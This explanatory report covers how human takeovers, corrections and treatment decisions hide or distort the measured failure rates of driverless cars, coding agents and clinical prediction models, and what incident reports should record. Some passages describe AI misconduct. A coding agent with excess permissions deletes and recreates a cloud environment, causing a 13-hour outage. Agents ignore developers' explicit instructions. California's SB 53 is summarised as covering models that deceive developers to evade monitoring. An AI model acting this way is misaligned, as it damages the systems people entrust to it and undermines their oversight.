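A driverless car can still get help from people elsewhere. In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car over a wireless link. In remote assistance, the software keeps driving while a person gives it information or advice, such as how to get past a blocked lane. Waymo uses remote assistance staff, so its crash rate reflects how the software performs with their help.

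The crash reports do not show how much remote staff contribute. The federal form has a category for a remote operator, but it does not distinguish driving the car from advising it. In the IIHS data, every incident listed as having no operator came from Waymo, and every incident listed as having only a remote operator came from its former competitor Cruise. Waymo also uses remote staff, so the category does not reliably show whether anyone was helping the car.

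Remote assistants probably prevent few crashes that develop within seconds, because they would have to notice the danger and respond over a wireless link. Waymo's software alone would have the same crash rate as people only if the assistants had prevented about 128 reportable crashes, two for every one that happened. That is hard to believe, but a small effect is possible. An assistant's advice could also cause a crash, which would then be recorded as the AI's.

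Remote help is more likely to hide cars that get stuck. In Munich, a remote operator resolved five of the eight cases in which the van could not continue. None of these cases would appear in crash statistics, although cars that often stop in traffic are a nuisance and sometimes a danger. California's new rules require companies to report immobilised driverless cars. The California DMV mentions human drivers and remote drivers when it explains which manual interventions count, but not remote assistants. A company might therefore not have to report a car that starts moving again on an assistant's advice.

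### Why driverless results do not carry over

The driverless record comes from a system that its maker had already judged good enough to drive alone. A company that knew its software would crash 10 times per million miles, as in the invented fleet, would probably keep its drivers, so that software would have no driverless record. California also requires a company to test with a safety driver and submit a safety case before it can test without one. Good results from systems that pass these checks are therefore weak evidence about systems that still need supervision.

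The findings on Waymo's driverless cars may not apply to the company's test cars with operators. The driverless cars operated only in places and conditions that Waymo had approved for them, while the test cars may be running new software or driving in a new city. Teoh and colleagues limit their conclusion to the driverless cars they studied and warn that it may not hold for other companies or for the places where Waymo expands next.

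Companies also choose which data to release. As of December 2025, Waymo was the only company that had released enough for a rigorous analysis, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, including 38 in 2023. Cruise withdrew the cars that year after one dragged a pedestrian. IIHS could not compare Cruise's crash rate with that of human drivers because it did not have Cruise's mileage.

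## Takeovers of software agents and clinical AI

A software agent is a language model that can act on a computer, for example by editing files and running commands. People use agents mostly for programming, and the developer who sets the task can stop the agent, correct it or finish the work by hand. Similarly, when a hospital's model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, doctors step in with treatment. In both settings, as in a car, people often prevent the event that would have shown how good the AI is. But the records look very different from crash reports, and in hospitals they usually make the AI look worse than it is rather than better.

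### How often users step in

A developer can refuse an agent's request for permission to act, interrupt it while it works, or send a message afterwards that corrects or rejects the result. The developer can also take over the work entirely. Researchers usually count these interventions by turn, which is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 sessions, including some from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*, for cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. Figures on permission come from Anthropic's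 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

| What users did | How often | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a request for permission | 3% of requests | Anthropic |
| Rejected a plan the agent had proposed | 39% of plans | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent (new users) | 5% of turns | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent (experienced users) | About 9% of turns | Anthropic |
| Interrupted the agent (open-source developers) | 4.5% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
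| Pushed back after the agent had stopped | 45.7% of turns | Baumann and colleagues |
| Took over the repair | 5.5% of visible repairs | Tang and colleagues |

The takeover rate therefore depends on the definition even more than it did for Waymo's disengagements. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Corrections are more prominent in what developers remember. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of these, 65 percent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky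 or destructive command.

Users' experience also affects the interruption rate. Anthropic's newer users let the agent act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, presumably because they had stopped checking each step in advance. If half of all turns come from experienced users, who interrupt 9 percent of them, and half from new users, who interrupt 5 percent, the overall rate is 7 percent. If the number of turns then doubles and all the additional ones come from new users, the rate falls to 6 percent, even though the agent is no better. Claude Code's user base did double between January and mid-February 2026.

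An approval does not show that anyone checked the action. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have cared less than real users would, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, planting errors lets researchers measure how many dangerous actions people let through, which they cannot learn from ordinary logs.

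If real users were equally inattentive, their refusals would hide little. Recorded harm would be about 86 percent of what the agent would cause if nobody answered its requests. In the invented fleet, by comparison, drivers took over in 90 of 100 dangerous errors. Corrections during and after the work could hide much more than refusals, but no comparable experiment has measured them.

Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Human refusals should fall as a result, even if the model stays the same. If a company plans to remove the human reviewer but keep the check, the actions it blocks count as part of the system's own performance rather than as prevented failures.

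### Finished tasks and repaired failures

Completion rates usually measure the user and the agent together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) defines success as accomplishing what the person set out to do. An agent can meet this definition whether it gets the task right at once or needs four corrections, so the success rate does not show how well the agent would work without supervision.

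A language model rated the *SWE-chat* sessions for success and gave 87.5 percent of them at least 50 points out of 100, although users interrupted or pushed back in half of all turns. The ratings also exclude sessions that never reached the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing sessions that were abandoned and scored zero made up 10 percent of all sessions, the average would fall from 73.2 to 65.9. If they made up 30 percent, it would fall to 51.2.

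Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which an agent went wrong and the developer objected. The conversation showed a resolution in 1,504 of them. In 91.5 percent of these resolved episodes, the agent made the repair after the developer complained, and in 3.0 percent it corrected itself. The 3.0 percent figure does not measure the share of errors that agents can correct on their own, because the developer's complaint is a competing event. Once the developer has pointed out the error, nobody can learn whether the agent would have found it a few minutes later.

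A developer who notices a small bug may fix it in the editor without mentioning it in the conversation, while one whose explicit instruction the agent ignored is more likely to say so. Tang and colleagues warn that their data therefore cover ignored instructions more completely than minor coding errors. Over the period they studied, faulty code made up a falling share of the episodes and ignored instructions a rising share. Agents may have become better at writing code, but developers may also have stopped commenting on bugs they can fix quickly.

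AI failures that cause an incident can still be attributed to a human. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service was interrupted after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says the cause was user error, not AI, because someone had misconfigured the access controls. It also says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

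Both accounts can be true. The configuration may have given the agent more power than intended, and the agent may then have used that power badly. Unlike in the Houston crash, the failure could be attributed to a human without a takeover, because the permissions mistake came before the agent acted. Amazon argues that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer given the same task would have done so.

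### Faults that surface weeks later

When a vehicle crashes after a takeover, it does so within seconds, but a software fault can go unnoticed until someone uses the feature it affects. By then a developer may have edited the agent's code, approved it and forgotten about it.

Developers usually submit code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that becomes part of the project when someone merges it. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged pull requests from agents for 30 days. In 4.5 percent of cases, a later pull request fixed a fault that the first had introduced. About half of these fixes came in the first week, so a seven-day window would miss the other half. The odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects over the same period.

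Thirty days is probably too short as well. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects. It treated other kinds of change as competing events, because a line that someone deletes while reorganising a file can no longer need a bug fix. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the agents' lines and 2.7 percent of the human ones. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that among merged lines that were later changed for any reason, the median time to change was about 40 days. Agents' code was not changed sooner than human code, and bug fixes made up similar shares of the changes to each. The evidence on whether agents' code needs more repair is therefore mixed, but the delay is long in every dataset.

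Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes written by an agent and 1,000 written by people. Reviewers catch most of the agent's obvious faults, so those that remain tend to be subtle and appear late. Developers edit 400 of the agent's changes before merging them, and these tend to be the difficult ones. Those 400 changes account for 20 of the 35 incidents linked to the agent's changes within 90 days.

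| Incidents per 1,000 changes | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | 5 | 8 |
| Within 90 days | 35 | 24 |
| Within 90 days, with edited changes counted as human | 25 | 31 |

The agent looks safer than people with a one-day window but more dangerous with a 90-day window. If the company then attributes each change to whoever edited it last, the agent looks safer again, with 15 incidents in 600 changes compared with 44 in 1,400 for people.

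None of these figures describes the agent alone. Suppose the developers' edits also removed 60 faults that would each have caused an incident within 90 days, and caused 5 of the 35 incidents. Without the edits, the agent's changes would have caused 90 incidents per 1,000.

In real projects, it is often unclear whether work attributed to an agent was done by the agent alone. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. A human made substantive changes in 28 percent of them, including 6 percent in which all the substantive work was human. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues draw on the same dataset, so their comparison is partly between people and human-agent teams.

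A long window also picks up repairs unrelated to the original change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company where developers opened a bug fix in the same project within seven days of 45.5 percent of their merged pull requests. The figure was 5.3 percentage points higher after pull requests labelled as AI-written, but the developers who submitted these were busier. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which faulty code would not explain. After the analysis adjusted for how busy they were, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, well within chance.

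An analyst can often trace a software fault to the lines that caused it, which is an advantage over driving. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first found that 22.9 percent of the agents' pull requests were followed by a fix that touched at least one of the same files. When they checked what each fix repaired, the share fell to 4.5 percent. This check lets an analyst track fixes over a long period without counting many unrelated ones.

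### Warnings that prevent the predicted event

A hospital model that predicts deterioration only issues warnings, so the equivalent of a takeover is the treatment a warning prompts. If the treatment works, the predicted event does not happen and a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Treatment can therefore make the model seem less accurate than it is, whereas a driver's takeover hides the AI's errors.

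*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains why a clinical model's predictions may no longer be accurate once staff act on them. Developers fit the model to patients whose care it did not influence. After deployment, its predictions lead staff to give some high-risk patients effective treatment they would not otherwise have had.

For example, a model monitors 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 18 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The table shows what the hospital records if staff ignore the warnings, if treatment prevents 30 of the 40 deteriorations, and if it prevents 38.

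| | Warnings ignored | 30 events prevented | 38 events prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Warnings that come true | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Deteriorating patients the model had flagged | 69% | 36% | 10% |
| Area under the curve | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The model is the same in all three columns, but it appears useless in the last one because the hospital acted on its predictions so effectively.

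A team monitoring the model could easily mistake this for model decay, which *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* defines as a deployed model's performance deteriorating over time. The usual causes are changes in the patients, in how common the disease is, or in the relationship between measurements and outcomes. Successful treatment causes the last two. If the team retrains the model on the new records, it will learn that patients with these warning signs rarely deteriorate. It will stop flagging them, staff will stop giving the extra treatment, and events like the 38 that were prevented will occur.

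The opposite can happen when a prediction leads doctors to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical case of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model estimates a 9 percent chance of survival, but the hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, which confirms the prediction. If 30 of 100 such patients would have survived with ECMO and none without it, the model would greatly underestimate survival with treatment, but its record would look excellent because all 100 would die untreated.

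*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), by van Amsterdam and colleagues, identifies which models cause harm in this way yet still do well at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment. It also finds that worse separation may be a sign that deployment helped. A rise or fall in accuracy after deployment is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is doing good.

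Patients' outcomes are a better guide. In the example, treatment reduces the number of patients who deteriorate from 58 to 28. A hospital could detect this reduction by introducing the model in randomly chosen wards and comparing them with the others by intention-to-treat. This comparison measures the combined effect of the model and the staff who respond to it. To evaluate the predictions themselves, researchers need the hypothetical strategy. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* takes this approach and aims to predict how a disease would progress without treatment, while allowing for competing risks.

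### Outcomes that human decisions hide

In the hospital example every patient has a recorded outcome, but for some it is the outcome with treatment. In other settings a human decision means that no outcome exists at all. Judges, for example, use models that predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) writes it as

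Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0,

where Y* is the true outcome, Y the recorded one and D the decision, here 1 for release. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats selective labels and the effects of an intervention as separate problems, though both can occur in the same data.

When a developer corrects a coding agent's code and merges it, the project's records show how the corrected code performs. If the developer discards the code instead, its faults never appear. About 40 percent of the code that agents produced in *SWE-chat* never reached a commit, a saved version of the project. Counting all rejected work as failure would overstate how often agents fail. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7 percent of rejected pull requests reflected clear agent failures.

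A model trained on selective labels also estimates something narrower than its users may think. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), it estimates the probability of an outcome among people whom a human had already judged likely to have it. Weighting fails if experts always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, as it did when the fleet's drivers took over in every daytime episode.

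When decision-makers differ in strictness, comparing their results can provide failure rates that can't be calculated from the stricter one's records alone. Suppose a court assigns defendants to two judges at random, 100 to each. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 fail to appear. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the additional 30 defendants account for 12 of the failures, a rate of 40 percent, compared with 10 percent among those whom both judges would release.

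Developers differ from one another at least as much as judges might. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1 percent. A company could use this variation to learn what close supervision prevents, but only if it assigned tasks to developers at random. Otherwise, developers who rarely intervene may have easier tasks.

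Without random assignment, what the decision-maker knew but did not record remains a problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers when a judge may have seen something that is not in the data. An exact answer requires the same assumptions as weighting for informative censoring.

### Rerunning the agent, but not the patient

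A software project can often be copied exactly, whereas a road simulation needs a model of how other drivers would have reacted. If the log contains the state of the project and the conversation just before an interruption, an engineer can restart the agent from that point several times and let it continue uninterrupted. If the agent deletes the wrong data in 6 of 20 runs, the interruption prevented 0.3 failures on average.

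This works best when the task stays inside the copy. An agent that emails a customer or changes a live website affects people, who cannot be reset to an earlier state. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, so most could probably be repeated safely. But the rest likely include some of the most harmful actions, and an engineer would have to simulate them.

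The user is also part of the environment, because the rerun needs somebody to answer if the agent stops to ask a question. Researchers have turned *SWE-chat* sessions into tasks with simulated users. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instructs its simulated user to match the broad rates of real sessions, accepting the result about 55 percent of the time, correcting a detail about 30 percent of the time and reporting a failure about 7 percent of the time. This makes the conversation realistic, but the rates reflect how people responded to the agents they had. Someone working with a much better agent would correct it less often and might also check it less carefully, and a test with fixed rates cannot show either change.

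Reruns also depend on records that many developers don't keep. Only 20 percent of those Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit their agents' actions.

Clinicians can't rerun a patient's case to see what a different treatment would have done. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases where the outcome is certain, and experts' guesses about what would have happened for the others. These guesses are useful when nothing better exists, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decisions.

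Simple bounds carry over to hospitals more easily. In the example where treatment prevents 30 events, 10 of the 100 warnings come true and 90 do not. Any of those 90 patients might have deteriorated without treatment, so between 10 and 100 percent of the warnings were correct. To narrow this range, a hospital can record a new model's warnings for a few months without showing them to staff. In the example, this would reveal the true figure of 40 percent. That figure would still describe the risk under the hospital's usual care, because doctors notice and treat deteriorating patients without a model's help.

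## What an incident report should record

A hospital can test a new model silently because its own records contain both the warnings and the outcomes. Researchers who study cars have to rely on company reports, which omit most of the information needed to correct for takeovers. The table lists seven kinds of information that would make this correction possible, the error each one corrects, and whether companies already provide it under NHTSA's Standing General Order. The last column is based on NHTSA's and IIHS's descriptions of the reporting form.

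| What to record | Error it corrects | Already in the federal reports? |
|---|---|---|
| When each function switched on or off | Failures reassigned to the human | Only whether the system was on in the last 30 seconds |
| Who started each takeover, and why | Accidental takeovers that look deliberate | Only if the written narrative mentions it |
| What the AI and the human did before the harm | Crashes that a takeover caused, charged to the AI | Partly |
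| Outcome and severity | Comparisons of scratches with serious crashes | Yes |
| Time from takeover to harm | Results that depend on one attribution window | No |
| Miles, hours or tasks in each mode | Counts that grow with the fleet | No |
| A random sample of takeovers without harm | Prevented failures missing from the record | No |

An incident report should have a separate entry for the time from takeover to harm when the harm comes late. For most car crashes, a log of who was in control already gives this time. But a fault in an agent's code may surface 40 days after a developer edited the code, and by then nobody will think of the edit unless the report links back to it.

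### Gaps in the record of two Ford crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people in total. Even with Ford's help and the cars' memory modules, federal investigators could not recover all the information listed in the first three rows of the table.

Between 113 and 86 seconds before the Philadelphia crash, BlueCruise went from standby to off, back to standby, then to hands-on driving, and finally to hands-free driving. The NTSB notes that this kind of data does not distinguish changes made by the driver from those made by the system. That hardly mattered here, because the system then stayed on until impact. If the car had crashed during those 27 seconds, the data would not have shown whether the driver had taken over or the system had disengaged on its own.

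In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the system's view of the road recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason. Federal rules do not require carmakers to record such data. Another module recorded where the driver was looking. He looked ahead for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds before the crash, but the system had classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Someone who saw only that classification would think an attentive driver had failed to notice a stationary car. Companies should therefore report the measurements along with the system's interpretation of them.

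In April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to make new Level 2 cars record when the system was available, when it was engaged, when a driver tried and failed to engage it, what alerts it gave and which faults it had. Those records would provide much of the history of control. The history should list steering and speed separately, because a driver who presses the accelerator, as in Katy, may override the system's speed control and leave its steering on. It should also be precise to a tenth of a second, because Xiaomi's timeline, in whole seconds, was too coarse to show whether the driver could have stopped.

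No sensor records why a driver took over. Seegert and colleagues suggested asking the driver immediately afterwards. A car could do this with a spoken question and a few standard answers, including "I didn't mean to." Some answers will be wrong, because a frightened driver may blame the car for another road user's mistake, but the answers would still help an analyst decide which logs to examine first.

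An incident report should record the severity of a crash because a late takeover can soften a crash without preventing it. A driver who brakes from 60 to 40 mph before impact removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy. The federal form already asks about injuries and damage, but IIHS found that "minor damage" sometimes meant a scratched bumper and sometimes seemed to mean something like a broken rear windshield. IIHS wants companies to choose from coded types of damage and to use the same injury scale as the police.

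### A model report for the invented fleet

The fleet's drivers took over 490 times, and 475 of those takeovers ended without a crash. Suppose the company picks 100 of the 475 at random, replays each one in simulation without the takeover, and records the reason each driver gave.

| Reason the driver gave | Takeovers | Followed by a crash within 30 seconds | Harmless takeovers sampled | Replays that ended in a crash |
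|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car was about to hit something or leave its lane | 120 | 11 | 23 | 11 |
| Another road user did something unexpected | 90 | 2 | 19 | 3 |
| Car drove uncomfortably | 230 | 0 | 48 | 1 |
| Did not mean to take over | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| No answer | 30 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 490 | 15 | 100 | 16 |

The reasons drivers give for taking over are useful but cannot replace the replays. About half of the sampled drivers who thought a crash was imminent were right, and one who complained only of discomfort had also prevented a crash.

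If 16 of 100 sampled takeovers prevented a crash, the company can report that about 76 of all 475 did, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 110. The true number is 78.

| Entry | Fleet's figure |
|---|---|
| Miles with the system on | 10 million |
| Miles driven by hand | 10 million |
| Crashes with the system on at impact | 10 |
| Crashes with the system on in the last 5 seconds | 19 |
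| Crashes with the system on in the last 30 seconds | 25 |
| Other crashes under manual control | 20 |
| Takeovers | 490 |
| Takeovers without a crash | 475 |
| Estimated crashes prevented | 76 (50 to 110) |
| Crashes per million miles, AI alone | 9.8 (6.0 to 13.5) |

The estimate of 9.8 counts the 10 crashes with the system on, the 76 prevented crashes, and 12 of the 15 crashes that followed a takeover. It assumes that investigators were right that drivers caused the other three. The range from 6.0 to 13.5 doesn't depend on that assumption, because its lower end counts none of the 15 against the AI and its upper end counts all of them.

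With the sample, the whole range for the AI's own rate is well above the manual rate of 2.0 per million miles. The logs alone would give a range of 1.0 to 50, which includes the manual rate. A regulator could conclude that the AI should not drive alone, and a buyer could see on the same page that the supervised car had 25 crashes in 10 million miles. The report gives three attribution windows, so neither would have to accept the company's choice.

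The range accounts only for sampling error. The replays could also be wrong, especially if the cameras missed the hazard that made a driver take over. If the replays failed to reproduce a quarter of the crashes, the count would be 12 instead of 16, and the estimate for the AI alone would fall to 7.9. The report should therefore name the software version and state how the simulation models other road users.

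### What NHTSA declined to require

NHTSA's notice of May 2026, which kept the order unchanged, rejected three requests that bear on this model report.

The first was each fleet's monthly mileage by location, which IIHS had requested. NHTSA replied that adding it would shift the order's focus away from early warning of defects and increase the work. The agency can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

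The order does work as an early warning, because an investigator can spot a possible defect from a single report, such as one of a car driving into a fire engine, without knowing the crash rate. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 alleged crashes of automated driving systems and 787 of Level 2 systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

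But mileage would improve the warning too. If a company's reports double in a year, its software may have become worse or its fleet may have doubled, and no one can tell which from the reports alone. The cost also looks modest. NHTSA expects about 110 companies to spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million. Reporting mileage would add 2,640 hours a year, or 14 percent, and about $330,000 if each company spent two hours a month on it, which is the time NHTSA allows for one crash report. Breaking the mileage down by location might take longer.

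The current workload may also be lighter than NHTSA's estimate, which assumes about 9,100 initial crash reports a year. The 1,304 crashes reported in the second half of 2025 are a rate of about 2,400 a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because NHTSA allowed for growth in the number of equipped cars and one crash can produce several reports. The agency considers its Level 2 estimate consistent with the reports it has received.

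The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told NHTSA that the data have limited use because they are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles travelled. But the Alliance's list of recommended changes does not include reporting mileage. The NTSB had asked for mileage in 2017, along with a standard format for reporting incidents and crashes. In 2026 it classified NHTSA's response as unacceptable and closed the recommendation. The recommendations that replaced it do not mention mileage.

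NHTSA also declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the work involved. This objection would be strong if a company had to write up every takeover. At two hours each, reports on the fleet's 475 harmless takeovers would take 950 hours. Reports on a random sample of 100 would take 200 hours, plus time for the replays, and the AI's own estimated rate would still be well above the manual rate. NHTSA did not discuss sampling in its response.

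The third request was for independent verification. Marsh (2026), in *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, asked for standard definitions, categories and metrics on behalf of the company Robo Shepherd. NHTSA lists that submission among those seeking some form of additional checking. The agency answered that checks would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It already compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

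Crash reports can be audited after companies submit them, although verifying them beforehand would cause too much delay. Audits matter most for harmless takeovers, because they produce no police report or news story to compare with the company's account. An inspector could choose 10 of the fleet's 100 sampled takeovers and repeat the replays from the original logs. NHTSA (2026) reported to Congress that it is also studying trip recorders that work independently of the manufacturer's system, as well as the effects of different types of disengagement.

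The agency may return to these questions when it turns the order into a permanent regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* expected a proposal in November 2025. The government's regulatory agenda still listed it as forthcoming in July 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). NHTSA was still developing it at the end of that month and does not appear to have published it since. Sidley had earlier said the rule might also expand what companies must report.

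### Unknown crashes and redacted narratives

Better report fields can't capture a crash that the manufacturer never hears about. The NTSB examined how Ford had learned of all 35 Level 2 crashes it reported between July 2021 and December 2025. Ford learned of one, the San Antonio crash, from social media and another, the Philadelphia crash, from an NTSB inquiry.

| How Ford learned of the crash | Number |
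|---|---|
| Driver or driver's representative | 16 |
| Complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Data sent by the car | 2 |
| Social media | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

In one of the two cases attributed to data from the car, the driver reported the crash, according to the description. Ford's cars were sending data to the company to evaluate BlueCruise, not to detect crashes.

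Because the reports rely on drivers, they are probably less complete for crashes that followed a takeover. As in the Autopilot investigation, a driver who took over 20 seconds before the crash may never mention the system.

The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. Consumer Reports proposes that any company technically able to receive data from its cars should have to identify and report the incidents. Automatic notification would be the more useful of the two for crashes after a takeover, provided the car also sends the time the system switched off.

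Even when a company reports a crash, the public may not learn what happened. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. The narrative is often the only part of a report that explains a takeover.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, show the effect. In each, a Tesla stopped in a live freeway lane and was hit from behind, and its driver died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and give the speed as zero, but Tesla withheld all three fields, according to The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or why they stopped.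 Full Self-Driving is designed to hand back control if the driver ignores its warnings, and to stop the car if the driver still doesn't respond. The stops could have been failed handovers of this kind, or the software could have made a dangerous error by braking for an obstacle that wasn't there.

IIHS asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting entire narratives. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information but it will keep reviewing which redactions it can lift. A separate field for the history of control would partly avoid this dispute. A company may have a case for keeping its software's reasoning secret, but the time the system switched off reveals very little about how it works.

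### Averted harm in European and Californian law

Laws on AI incidents outside driving need to address the same two gaps: harm that a person averted and harm that occurred after a person stepped in.

| Rule | Harm that a human averted | Harm after a takeover | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Not reportable | Reportable if the system was on in the last 30 seconds | None |
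| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | Unclear | Reportable if the system was on in the last 5 seconds | Distance driven, at least yearly |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Not reportable | Reportable if the AI probably contributed | None |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Reportable if a malfunction could have caused serious harm | Reportable if a malfunction contributed | Sales, and frequency of use where practicable |
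| California's SB 53 (the most powerful AI models) | Reportable only for some deception by a model | Reportable if loss of control caused death or injury | None |

Of the five rules, only the European driver-assistance rule requires a distance as well as a count. The sentence that the carmakers' alliance quotes from it refers to a "safety-critical occurrence" but does not specify whether that requires a collision. The rule also applies only once a manufacturer becomes aware of the occurrence, and a manufacturer would rarely hear of successful takeovers unless its cars reported them. In June 2026, countries including the United States, China and Japan adopted a global regulation for automated driving systems. According to NHTSA, the draft included provisions on monitoring cars after deployment.

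Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly leads" to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report once it has established that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and for most incidents the deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident.

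The Act therefore tests for causation instead of setting an attribution window. If a power company's staff switch off a faulty AI controller and the grid fails an hour later, the failure is reportable if the AI probably contributed, no matter how long it had been off. A drawback is that the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. If the staff switch the controller off in time to prevent a failure, no serious incident has occurred and the provider has nothing to report under this duty. But the Act requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, so evidence of the takeover may exist. The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle law.

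The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further and shows that mandatory reporting can cover averted harm. Its definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that "might have led" to death or a serious deterioration in health. Suppose dosing software recommends ten times the correct amount of a drug and a nurse catches the error. If the software malfunctioned, the manufacturer has to report it even though the patient was not harmed. As with California's new rules for test cars, the duty to report depends on what counts as a malfunction.

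California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models and lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If an engineer shuts a model down before anyone gets hurt, none of these three applies. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It requires no injury, so a developer has to report the deception even if staff stopped the model before it caused harm.

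### Incentives to take over, or not to

A reporting rule changes the behaviour it measures. Suppose a regulator allowed at most 30 takeovers per million miles. The fleet has 49, so its drivers would have to skip 190 of their 490 takeovers. If those 190 were chosen at random, about 30 of them would have prevented a crash, so the fleet would meet the limit but have more than twice as many crashes. Drivers would choose better than that, but they have to decide before they know how the situation will end.

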